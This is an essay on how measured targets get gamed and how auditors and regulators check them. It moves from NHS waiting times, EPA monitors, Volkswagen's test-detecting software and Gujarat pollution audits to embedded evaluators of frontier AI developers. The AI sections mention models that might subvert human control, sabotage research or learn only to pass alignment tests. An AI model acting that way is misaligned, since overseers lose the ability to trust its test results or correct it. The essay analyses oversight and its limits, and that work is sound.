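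One medical student said that a computer system lit up a patient's name "like a Christmas tree" after three hours, and that managers then wanted the patient moved anywhere else, even in the case of a heart attack. This was in some ways a textbook case of target displacement, but *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found that the target also substantially reduced deaths.

The researchers had no data from before the four-hour target and no hospitals without it, so they could not make an ordinary before-and-after comparison. Instead, they used bunching, a method that infers the effect of a threshold from how cases pile up on one side of it. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. More than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit.

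Gruber and colleagues first estimated how long patients would have stayed without the limit. They fitted a smooth curve to stays under three hours or over 400 minutes, which the target was unlikely to have affected, and used it to fill in the range between. They required the surplus of patients just before four hours to equal the shortage after it. By comparing actual stays with the curve, they estimated that the target had cut the average stay by 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients in the affected range. Patients whose stays it cut from over four hours to under four left 59 minutes sooner on average.

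Working out the effect on deaths was harder. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them into the hour before the limit would raise that hour's death rate even if the target harmed nobody. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the death rate to expect from the change in the mix of patients alone:

expected rate = ρA + (1 − ρ)B

Here ρ is the share of patients in that hour who would have left then even without the target. A is the death rate those patients would have had without the target, and B is the same rate for the patients who would have stayed longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ is 60%, A is 3% and B is 4%. The expected death rate without the target is then 3.4%. If 2.9% of the patients die, the target has reduced the death rate by half a percentage point.

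In the real data, deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, lower than expected. Deaths within a year were about 0.3 percentage points, or 3%, lower, so most of the early gain lasted at least that long. The relative reduction was smaller after a year mainly because many more patients die from all causes over that period. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, where Hoe and Stoye worked, calculated that the one-year result meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 (*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*).

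The target still distorted medical decisions. Doctors admitted 12% more of the affected patients to hospital and ordered about 5% more tests. The extra admissions brought no detectable increase in procedures or in time spent on the wards, so many of them were probably made to meet the time limit. But they cost the government money, and total costs over 30 days rose by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only a year, the cost was about $43,000 per year of life saved, around the upper end of what Britain normally accepts.

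The evidence suggests that the target saved lives through faster treatment rather than extra admissions. Gruber and colleagues compared 36 groups of diagnoses and found that in the more severe groups the target cut waits and deaths by more, but did not increase admissions by more. They also compared days when the wards were full with days when they were empty. The target caused far fewer extra admissions on crowded days, but its effect on deaths was about the same. The largest gains were among patients with conditions such as sepsis and stroke, where delay is dangerous, and there was no effect for several cancers, where a few hours matter little. Writing on VoxEU, the three economists acknowledged that this part of the evidence is not causal.

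The main result depends on two assumptions. One is that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours, for example because doctors neglected them to hurry others through. Gruber and colleagues looked for this in several ways and found little sign of it. The other is that staff did not pick particular kinds of patients to rush. A target cannot change anyone's age, so an unexplained jump in age at four hours would mean that staff were selecting by age or something related to it. Neither age nor arrival by ambulance showed such a jump. Sex and previous illness did, but the differences were small, and the hurried patients had been slightly sicker to begin with, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low.

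Falsified times do not explain the result either. If staff record times honestly, each final digit from 0 to 9 should appear equally often. The recorded digits suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. In 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, which would be strange if they could easily have avoided the fines by editing a few more records.

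The study is narrower than its headline suggests. It estimates what would have happened if the government had removed the four-hour limit but left staffing, computers and funding unchanged. It does not compare the NHS of 2012 with one that never had the target, and it would not detect harm to patients elsewhere in the hospital, such as those waiting for a follow-up appointment. But it is much stronger evidence than the official waiting times, because it measures deaths, which hospitals cannot easily misreport.

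### Death ceilings, air monitors and diesel cars

Safety regulators count deaths too, and officials who are held responsible for the count may have more room to adjust it. In 2004 China began a programme to reduce accidental deaths by giving each province "death ceilings", one for each category of accident. Exceeding a ceiling damaged provincial officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared reported deaths with the ceilings and found that the numbers changed abruptly at the ceiling in every category, which suggests manipulation. Officials can make roads and mines safer, but they can't control accidents precisely enough to stay just under a ceiling year after year.

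The programme may have saved lives nonetheless. Fisman and Wang found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials incentives to improve safety, though the size of the difference is hard to determine if the officials reporting the deaths had reason to misreport them. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman recommended that anyone designing such incentives imagine being a safety inspector subject to them, and work out how the inspector could improve safety and how they could manipulate the measure.

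US air pollution monitoring offers clearer evidence because an independent record exists. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether counties meet national limits on particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust. Factories in a county that fails face stricter permits, more inspections and larger fines, and the county may eventually lose federal highway money. To save money, the EPA let many monitoring sites sample only once every six days, which roughly halved their running costs, and it published the sampling dates in advance.

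Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare air pollution near 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on the unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so without gaming the days should look alike.

Zou's further checks make an innocent explanation hard to sustain:

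- Sites that took samples every day showed no gap on the same calendar.
- Nor did monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit.
- When a six-day monitor closed, the gap around it disappeared.
- The gap exceeded 7% after a month in which pollution had risen above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean.

Factories rarely know how close their county is to the limit, and a single plant has little reason to cut back unless others do the same. Local governments know how close the county is, and they have the most to lose. On bad days, they also issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and use less energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that governments were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings, so most of the pollution gap must have had other causes. Large gaps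 were more common in counties with many makers of wood products. These plants pollute heavily and often run well below capacity, so they can presumably adjust their output from one day to the next.

The gaming gave residents slightly cleaner air one day in six and did not make the other five days worse. When monitors closed, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and barely changed on the rest, so people had been cutting back for a day and then returning to normal. But the gaming made recorded pollution too low. If pollution on the ground followed the satellite measure, a gap of 1.6% between monitored and unmonitored days made average pollution look about 1.3% lower than it was, and a gap of 7% made it look nearly 6% lower. The second error could matter a great deal to a county near the limit. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) reports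 evidence of a blunter tactic, shutting the monitor down.

Volkswagen went further than any county by installing software that detected emissions tests. The software was in about 590,000 diesel vehicles sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, with the emissions controls turned down, models with smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, and those with larger engines emitted up to nine times.

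The official test could not have revealed this, however accurate its instruments, because the test itself triggered the low emissions. The discovery began in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured high emissions from the cars on the road (DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). By then Volkswagen had been selling such cars for about five years. Even after the scandal broke, the EPA did not know the full extent of the cheating. In November 2015 it accused the company of cheating with certain larger diesels from model years 2014 to 2016, and Volkswagen then told the agency that all its larger American diesels since 2009 had contained the software. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion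 to settle civil claims. The EPA now screens cars for such software.

### How the responses differed

People in these cases responded to the indicator in four main ways, and each affected safety differently.

| Response | Examples | Effect on the underlying goal | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted effort | Bristol's cancelled follow-ups; ambulance depots allegedly moved to towns | Real gains where somebody measured, losses elsewhere | Clinical incident forms; inspections |
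| Reclassified data | "Corrected" ambulance times; altered waiting lists; trolleys counted as beds; probably some Chinese accident deaths | None | Odd patterns in the data; spot checks |
| Timing | Extra staff in the measured period; cleaner air every sixth day | Real gains that last only while somebody measures | Surveys of doctors; satellite images |
| Behaviour specific to the test | Volkswagen's software | None outside the test | Measurements on the road |

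Some cases fit more than one row. Hospitals that cancelled operations during the measured period both timed their effort to the measurement and took it from other patients. The English target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours had a similar effect, because in many areas patients could no longer book an appointment more than two days ahead.

An overseer can often find reclassified data by studying the developer's, hospital's or province's own numbers, since people who edit records tend to leave spikes and gaps. This is nearly useless for detecting shifted effort, because the reported numbers are true and the harm is in something nobody counts. Timing and test-specific behaviour also produce true readings, so somebody has to detect them by measuring independently, under ordinary conditions, and preferably when the people being measured do not expect it.

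A spike in recorded times just under a target does not prove cheating. Ambulance response times clustered just under eight minutes, and emergency department stays just under four hours. In many ambulance services, staff had probably edited the records. But in the emergency departments of 2011 to 2013, patients really were leaving sooner and fewer of them were dying, so an inspector who treated every spike as fraud would have punished hospitals for improving care.

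### When a crude target still did good

The four-hour limit was arbitrary. It applied regardless of how ill a patient was and led to thousands of pointless admissions. It still worked, for reasons that help predict where other crude targets might work.

An hour's delay can directly harm a patient with sepsis, so a hospital that really shortened the wait improved the patient's chances, whatever its motives. Publishing an AI developer's safety plan, by contrast, does not by itself protect anyone.

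Cheating was also harder than complying, at least by 2011. Computers tracked each patient from arrival, and fewer than 1% of the times looked false. LSE similarly concludes from Bevan's work that targets with sanctions can succeed where they accurately measure something important and are hard to manipulate, but may backfire where they are only proxies, as in policing. It lists ambulance response times among the measures that are hard to manipulate, although many ambulance services altered them. How easy an indicator is to game seems to depend less on its subject than on who records the data and whether anyone checks it.

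Most of the side effects were minor. An unnecessary night on a ward is unpleasant and costs money, but a missed glaucoma appointment can cause a patient to lose their sight. Both were predictable results of rewarding speed in one part of a hospital, and one was worse because of what staff gave up to achieve that speed. Before setting a target, an overseer should therefore ask what people will stop doing to meet it.

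The target also happened to put the most pressure on hospitals in cases where doctors were making mistakes. Patients with minor injuries usually left well within four hours, and staff treated obvious emergencies at once. Many of those who came close to the limit were seriously ill people whom doctors had not yet diagnosed. In 2020 the government was considering replacing the target with several others, including faster treatment for patients with specified severe conditions. The IFS thought this might save as many lives or more, but warned that hospitals often don't know what is wrong with a patient on arrival, and might alter the recorded diagnosis to suit the target. The four-hour limit applied to every patient regardless of diagnosis, so it also covered those who had been misdiagnosed.

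## Can auditors keep the indicators honest?

Satellite images revealed how American counties timed their pollution, and measurements on the road revealed Volkswagen's cheating. In both cases, the people taking the measurements did not depend on those they measured. Few governments have the staff to take such measurements routinely, so they often require companies to hire outside auditors. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor. This gives the auditor a conflict of interest, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year, and other companies hear which auditors are strict.

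An auditor can have a strong financial incentive to pass a factory that breaks the rules. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $1,000 a year from the factory and expects to keep it as a client for five more years. Reporting the violations would lose the client and cost the auditor $5,000. If a false pass has a 1% chance of being discovered, and the auditor would then lose a licence worth $100,000, the expected cost of lying is only $1,000. Some auditors will refuse to lie anyway, but they will lose clients to those who are willing, so audits can become less reliable overall even if no individual auditor becomes less honest.

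A government can reduce the gain from lying and raise its expected cost. If an official assigns the auditors and a common fund pays them, an auditor no longer loses the client by reporting honestly. If someone also repeats one audit in five, and a repeat always exposes a false pass, the expected cost of lying rises from $1,000 to $20,000.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested changes like these in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, often at a price too low to cover proper measurements.

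The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly selected 233 plants for a new system, leaving the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
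- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but when the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so a lack of skill probably did not cause the old false reports.

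By the end of the experiment, plants under the new system polluted less than the others by 0.21 standard deviations, averaged across pollutants. If pollution follows a bell curve, a reduction of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

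Auditors under the new system reported higher emissions than auditors under the old one, even though the plants they visited were cleaner. An official who compared only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse.

This is unusually strong evidence, because Duflo and colleagues assigned plants to the new audit system at random and measured the pollution itself. But they introduced the changes together, so nobody knows how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the bonuses. The regulator could also shut a plant down, and honest audits might have changed little if the plants had not expected anyone to act on them. And the auditors measured something that a second person could measure again, which is often not true of an AI model's safety.

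### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City later created an audit regime for AI with almost none of these protections. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. The law binds employers, not frontier developers, but it is a useful precedent. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when enforcement began in July 2023. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the audit report and tell applicants about the software in a notice posted with the job listing.

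The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the software selects most often. If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. When software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The guide by AI Audits USA describes a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, following a rule of thumb from American employment law. Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio may keep using the software under this law.

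The ratio is a narrow indicator. Software that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1, though it would be useless for finding good employees. The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If the software selects four out of ten people in one group and three out of ten in another, the second group's ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more person from that group would raise it to 1.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the documents that 391 employers should have published if they were using such software. They found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may have no such software, may believe that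 its software is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may treat groups roughly equally, but employers can also see their results before deciding whether the law applies to them, and those with low ratios have an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't. The published audits could therefore all be accurate and still give a misleading picture of hiring software as a whole.

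*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with people who worked in the regime, traces part of the problem to lobbying that narrowed the law's definition of covered software. The law makes employers hire the auditors, who struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. People in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public bias audit they could find by early November 2024, more than a year after enforcement began. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, for a city with many thousands of employers.

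The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which handles enforcement, did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of its work from July 2023 to June 2025. Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144*, a guide by a seller of hiring software, notes that the department relied on complaints to find violations and identified none in those two years. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), this approach could not work well because job applicants often do not know that software has screened them and so have no reason to complain.

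The department had also reviewed 32 companies and flagged one compliance issue, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of these reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

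The Comptroller's staff checked the department's work roughly as the technical staff in Gujarat checked the pollution auditors' work, by repeating it and comparing the answers. They published the result more than two years after enforcement began, and until then people could have mistaken a record of no violations for good news.

### How deep an audit of a frontier developer can go

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio in a spreadsheet, but checking whether a frontier developer is safe can require access to unreleased models, training data, internal messages and the staff who understand them. An organisation can claim to have audited a developer whether it read a summary or spent months inside the company.

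In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale to make such differences visible. They defined an audit as rigorous verification by a third party of a developer's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" depend on how much the auditor can see and how far the auditor can rule out being misled:

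- At level 1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more internal information, looks at the company's practices as a whole, and takes less on trust.
- At levels 3 and 4, the auditor increasingly rules out deception by the company. Level 4 involves continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to fool the auditor.

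Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels would need further research. A scale like this would help a regulator compare audits, but the levels mainly describe how confident the auditor can be. How much the public can verify depends on what the developer lets the auditor publish.

### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

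Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors. For now, outside scrutiny of American developers depends mostly on voluntary agreements. By autumn 2026, several developers had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI then announced that outsiders would work inside their offices.

Anthropic's main partner is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions,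 which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

Few of Anthropic's evaluators will get terms this good. The company is setting up three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Readers who hear that independent experts have reviewed the chapter should remember that Anthropic could have stopped those experts from publishing. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

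OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, each for a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company investigating whether models try to subvert human control, or the training meant to keep them or their successors in line. The team will look for such attempts in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and will examine whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure behaviours such as deception and manipulation. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models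 during training. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

OpenAI controls Apollo's access more tightly than Anthropic controls METR's. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically difficult, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it looks bad. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names.

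Apollo also faces an unusual restriction on publishing what employees tell it. OpenAI must formally attest to the information, or Apollo must establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that the team had skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, and Apollo had no other evidence. OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. This is a safeguard, but readers would still not learn what the engineer had said.

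| | SecureBio at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Narrow investigation | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Redaction | Anthropic must approve publication | Anthropic, within narrow limits | OpenAI, for confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Delay | Anthropic can withhold approval | No approval needed | OpenAI can request a delay |
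| Evaluator's right to object | Not part of the lowest tier's announced terms | Can publicly dispute redactions | Can explain how redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions |

The delays come from what OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls responsible disclosure periods. A short delay can be sensible, for example if an assessor finds a security flaw that attackers could use before OpenAI fixes it. The same delay could do more damage if the finding concerned a model that OpenAI was about to release.

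The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI chose good evaluators but has not kept its chief executive's promise. In September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic in giving evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI is giving them less than that, with access to selected staff and agreed models, though it describes this as only a first phase.

Neither company has adopted the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. Both choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters threatens the evaluators' independence. Money matters less for METR, at least, than it did for the pollution auditors. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own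 research and engineering. An evaluator of frontier models can do little without access, so the risk of losing it could influence a report much as the risk of losing a fee would.

METR's record suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far. In a May 2026 review, it publicly concluded that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its own conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic gave METR deeper access later that year, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. However, one case is weak evidence about what other developers would do, and evaluators whom developers never invited back would be hard to count.

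### What METR could not show its readers

In METR's largest test of this arrangement, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. This matters for safety because a company whose models rapidly improve their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages.

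The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though it was not confident about this.

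These conclusions appeared in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment was separate from the embedding agreement announced in October and had looser terms. Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

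Readers can still examine part of the argument. METR published an estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An outsider can ask whether such an index measures the right things, and METR noted that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. But in his discussion of the report, Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis bears directly on whether development will speed up further, and a reader who suspects that METR overlooked a bottleneck cannot check.

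This matters more because the evidence did not point clearly in one direction. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. METR's own staff disagreed. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. In May, by contrast, anyone who thought METR was too hard on Anthropic's survey could read METR's objections to the sample and the questions and dispute them.

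Not every report is heavily redacted. Earlier in 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted report, judged each redaction against published criteria, and considered all five appropriate. There were probably so few because of the subject, since a competitor would gain far more from an explanation of what makes AI research faster than from an argument that a model is not sabotaging anything.

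METR's access still helped readers, because it revealed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

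Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it presented an uncertain, borderline estimate as a clear negative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. An outsider with only the public report could not have raised that possibility with much confidence.

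### The case for confidentiality

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic justifies keeping such evidence private on the grounds that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents outside evaluators as the solution, because they can see the information and publish reasoned conclusions without releasing all of it.

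After METR published its assessment, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and worsen the risk METR was worried about. This argument is serious, because publishing a training technique that doubles the speed of research could well do more harm than an incomplete report.

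Safety and commercial reasons would both justify the same redactions. Anthropic would want to keep a technique that could help others accelerate from its competitors anyway, and it was then preparing to go public. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this supports them only modestly. Rapid progress alarms people worried about safety but attracts investors, so Anthropic had no clear interest in disputing that progress was rapid.

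In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that people talk about auditing and verification as if the science were more advanced than it is. A financial auditor can check accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. In her view, researchers cannot develop good standards while the judgements rest on evidence that only a few people have seen.

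Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because a second team could put an instrument in the same chimney. For a judgement like METR's, the nearest equivalent is for a second group of experts to read the same evidence and reach their own conclusion. They would not have to publish the evidence, which would avoid most of the danger McCandlish described. Congress could begin by subpoenaing Anthropic and reading the full report, a step Mowshowitz supports.

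## What did regulators know before major failures, and what did they do?

Even after an honest audit, a regulator may fail to act. In the three cases below, involving a bank, a hospital and an airliner, officials received serious warnings before a disaster, and official inquiries later traced who had received them. The cases show in detail how a warning can reach the right office and still change very little. Because all three ended badly, they cannot show how often regulators heed warnings.

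### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, as customers deposited the money they had raised. At the end of 2022, 94% of its deposits were not federally insured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. Bond prices fall when rates rise, and rates rose from 0.25% to 4.5% in 2022.

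On March 8, 2023, SVB's parent company announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after that, when California's banking regulator closed the bank. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, put the estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

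The Federal Reserve, or Fed, was SVB's main federal supervisor. Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco did the daily work under authority delegated by the Board of Governors in Washington. They could issue findings, which are instructions to fix a problem either immediately or within a reasonable time. They also rated the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), both overall and in areas such as management, sensitivity to market risk, and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it).

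#### The interest-rate warnings

SVB measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. Its directors set the bank's appetite for risk using the first, which estimated how a change in rates would affect income over the next year. The second, the economic value of equity, is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes, and it gives a longer view of the damage from a rise in rates. SVB had a limit for this measure too, and broke it on and off from 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review.

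Examiners could see the breaches in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the same review, reports that an examiner in 2020 proposed an advisory about the bank's failure to escalate and correct the breaches. In those years examiners raised such concerns only in written advice or spoken remarks and kept rating SVB's handling of market risk as satisfactory. They issued their first formal finding on the subject on November 15, 2022, less than four months before the bank failed. By then SVB's models had predicted rising income while its actual income fell.

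In April 2022, SVB responded to the breaches by changing its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. This reduced the measured risk.

Suppose a bank has assets worth $100 and deposits of $90, and so equity of $10. If its assets have a duration of five years, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates cuts their value by about 5%, or $5. The present value of the deposits also falls, which helps the bank, because cheap funding that stays for years is worth more when rates are high. If the bank assumes that its deposits have a duration of two years, their value falls by $1.80, so equity falls by $3.20, or almost a third. If it assumes four years, their value falls by $3.60 and equity falls by only $1.40, even though the bank has the same assets and the same depositors.

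SVB based its new assumption on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Fed's reviewers thought this evidence was weak, because many of the deposits were recent and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. SVB had discussed the change with supervisors in January 2022, and they documented no concerns that spring. The new assumption brought SVB back within its limit only temporarily. Rates kept rising, and SVB broke the limit again. Between March and July it also removed the hedges that would have protected it against higher rates, because it was relying on a short-term measure and focused on the risk of lower rates.

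SVB then did something similar with liquidity. From July 2022, rules for larger banks required it to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of its own stress test, and it failed that test repeatedly. By the end of August it was about $18 billion short. In October it revised two assumptions, which reduced the amount it needed by roughly $8 billion and $5 billion but gave it no more cash. The Fed's reviewers could not establish why managers had made the revisions, so they may not have been deliberate gaming. Supervisors knew about the revisions and planned to check in 2023 whether they were reasonable. Meanwhile, they accepted the bank's description of the 30-day shortfall as "operational", meaning that it had the assets but had not yet arranged ways to turn them into cash. The reviewers concluded that SVB had apparently broken the regulation, and that supervisors should have ordered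 it to raise more cash immediately.

#### Many findings, good ratings

Supervisors had 31 open findings on SVB when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. A table published by the Federal Reserve shows that only one was about interest-rate risk and six were about liquidity, while more than a dozen were about computer systems, data and information security. Those problems were real, but a large number of findings is weak evidence that supervisors are dealing with the problem most likely to make the bank fail.

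| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | SVB had serious weaknesses in information technology | Told the bank to expect an enforcement action, then dropped it |
| May 2021 | Growth was outpacing risk management | Rated SVB satisfactory overall and strong for liquidity |
| November 2021 | SVB had basic weaknesses in managing liquidity | Issued six findings; postponed new ratings by six months |
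| May 2022 | The bank's board, risk management and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three urgent findings |
| June 2022 | SVB had some of the largest unrealised bond losses of any bank | Put its parent company on a watch list; did not examine its interest-rate risk |
| August 2022 | SVB was failing its own liquidity test | Made their first downgrade since at least 2017; still rated liquidity satisfactory |
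| November 2022 | SVB's interest-rate models were unreliable | Issued the first finding on interest-rate risk; planned another downgrade |
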